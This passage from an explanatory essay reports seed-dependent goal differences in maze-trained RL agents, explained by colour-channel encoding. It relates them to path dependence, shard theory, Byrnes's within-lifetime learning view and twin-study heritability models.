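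Ramanauskas and Şimşek simplified the maze to a five-by-five grid without dead ends, which cut a training run from about 40 hours on a graphics processor to 40 minutes. They trained 100 agents that differed only in the seed, which set both the initial weights and the training mazes, and tested each agent on the same 1,000 new mazes. A competent agent reached an object in about 4 steps, compared with 96 for an agent that moved at random. Because an agent sometimes walks over one object on its way to the other, they counted a choice rate of about 80% as a full preference.

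Most of the agents were competent and strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line. Several had no preference but were just as competent. When the test offered a green line instead of a red one, many agents chose the line, while others still chose the gem.

The reason was the way the images encode colour. The agent receives separate values for red, green and blue, and yellow is a combination of red and green. An agent can learn to find the yellow line through the red values, the green values or both. An agent that relies on green will go to a green line, which can look like a preference for shape. When agents chose between a red line and a green line on black backgrounds, they split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference.

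Some results fit the colour explanation less well. An agent's preference between the red and green lines accounted for only 56% of the variance in its preference between the yellow gem and the red line. Agents trained on a red line, which appears in only one colour channel, also divided roughly evenly between a yellow line and a red gem. The researchers could not explain this.

A larger test involved 512 agents trained to reach a white line. Only one of them combined high competence with a strong preference for a white gem over a yellow line. At that rate, ten runs have only a 2% chance of including such an agent. Unusual agents like this one are why a study of evolved networks needs many seeds and several tests of each agent's goal.

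These results count against one version of low path dependence, in which training always finds the same goal. Hubinger's example of such a consistent bias was a classifier that always sorts by colour rather than shape. In a reply, Alex Turner attributed image classifiers' related preference for texture over shape mainly to training on small crops, which rarely show a whole shape. Hubinger answered that the data and the inductive bias both matter. The maze result is compatible with this, because the rival goals came from how the images were encoded, and the seed affected which one an agent learned.

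The experiment doesn't show when an agent settled on its goal, or whether an early intervention would have changed it. It also doesn't vary the learning method. A gradient-based run takes only 40 minutes, so 100 seeds take about 67 hours on one graphics processor. Researchers could train the same agents with ES, a GA and DFA, then compare the splits between the red and green lines. They should also save copies of the agents during training, since a preference that appears early and lasts would be much stronger evidence of path dependence than a difference between finished agents.

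### Shards, twins and upbringing

The connections in human brains also change largely by local rules, and researchers dispute how much early experience fixes people's values. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) summarises a theory by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, in which human values are "shards", or influences on decisions that particular situations activate. When a person sees a friend smile, the brain's reward system strengthens the thoughts that led to that moment, such as the decision to tell a joke. Repeated events like this build a value such as friendship.

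*Shard theory: is it true for humans?* describes Pope and Turner's example of a baby who likes juice. The baby learns to grab the pouch, then to move around looking for it, and then to keep track of where it might be. *Shard Theory*, an overview of the research programme, uses the same approach to try to explain how the pattern of reinforcement determines what artificial agents value.

The theory suggests how early rewards could have lasting effects. A child who comes to value friends will spend more time with them and receive more rewards of that kind. A different early reward could lead the child to spend time with different people and eventually develop different values. This is an inference from the theory, but it resembles the path dependence that arises when a model influences its own training data.

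Steven Byrnes agrees that people acquire goals by reinforcement learning during their lives, but doubts that early learning usually fixes them. In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, he says he thinks that, for the most part, people go on learning and settle into whatever suits their inborn reward system in their present circumstances, rather than keeping for life the patterns of thought and behaviour they learned as children.

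His main evidence is that adult personality is partly predictable from genes and mostly independent of upbringing, at least outside cases of serious abuse or neglect. Parenting can affect how children behave, but these effects fade as the children grow up. *The heritability of human values*, a critique of shard theory, similarly argues that the heritability of behavioural traits tends to rise with age. In a comment there, Byrnes said that he too finds twin studies compelling and sees no conflict between them and learning from scratch. He thinks inherited differences in the reward system are a major reason adults differ in heritable ways.

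He also argues that parents control little of a child's reward. A child might find defiant thoughts rewarding thousands of times a day, while a parent's praise comes a few times and may not be welcome. Large shifts in adult opinion, such as the change in American attitudes to gay marriage, are further evidence that people don't simply keep what they learned as children.

Twin studies are good evidence about upbringing, but they measure something different from the effect of chance. In the standard ACE model, which Byrnes also covers in *Heritability*, the variance of a trait has a genetic share $A$, a share $C$ from environments that make siblings alike, and a share $E$ for everything else. The correlations between identical and fraternal twins are

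$$r_{\text{identical}}=A+C,\qquad r_{\text{fraternal}}=\tfrac12A+C$$

If these are 0.5 and 0.25, then $A$ is 0.5, $C$ is zero and $E$ is 0.5. Half of the variance remains even between people with the same genes and home. Some of it is measurement error, and the rest comes from individual experience and chance. This result is compatible with parents having little ability to steer the outcome and with high run-to-run variability.

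A value of zero for $C$, the shared environment, doesn't show that parents have no effect. Scientific American's *There Is No Nature–Nurture War* explains that the shared environment includes only influences that make siblings more alike. If a parent's strictness makes one child obedient and another rebellious, the effect belongs to $E$. The twin evidence therefore counts against the idea that upbringing shapes adults in a uniform way, but it is weaker evidence about whether early events leave lasting traces in each person.

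Byrnes accepts that some early learning lasts, including regional accents and some childhood phobias. He thinks most patterns don't get stuck because people change jobs, homes and partners, and so try out many ways of behaving. One reply to his post adds that early experiences may also fix a person's language and identity, because reaching a very different one could take longer than a lifetime.

By the same explanation, an artificial network that keeps learning in varied surroundings could lose its early proxies in the way Byrnes describes, whichever local rule it uses. A network that trains on a single narrow task and then stops would be more likely to keep them.
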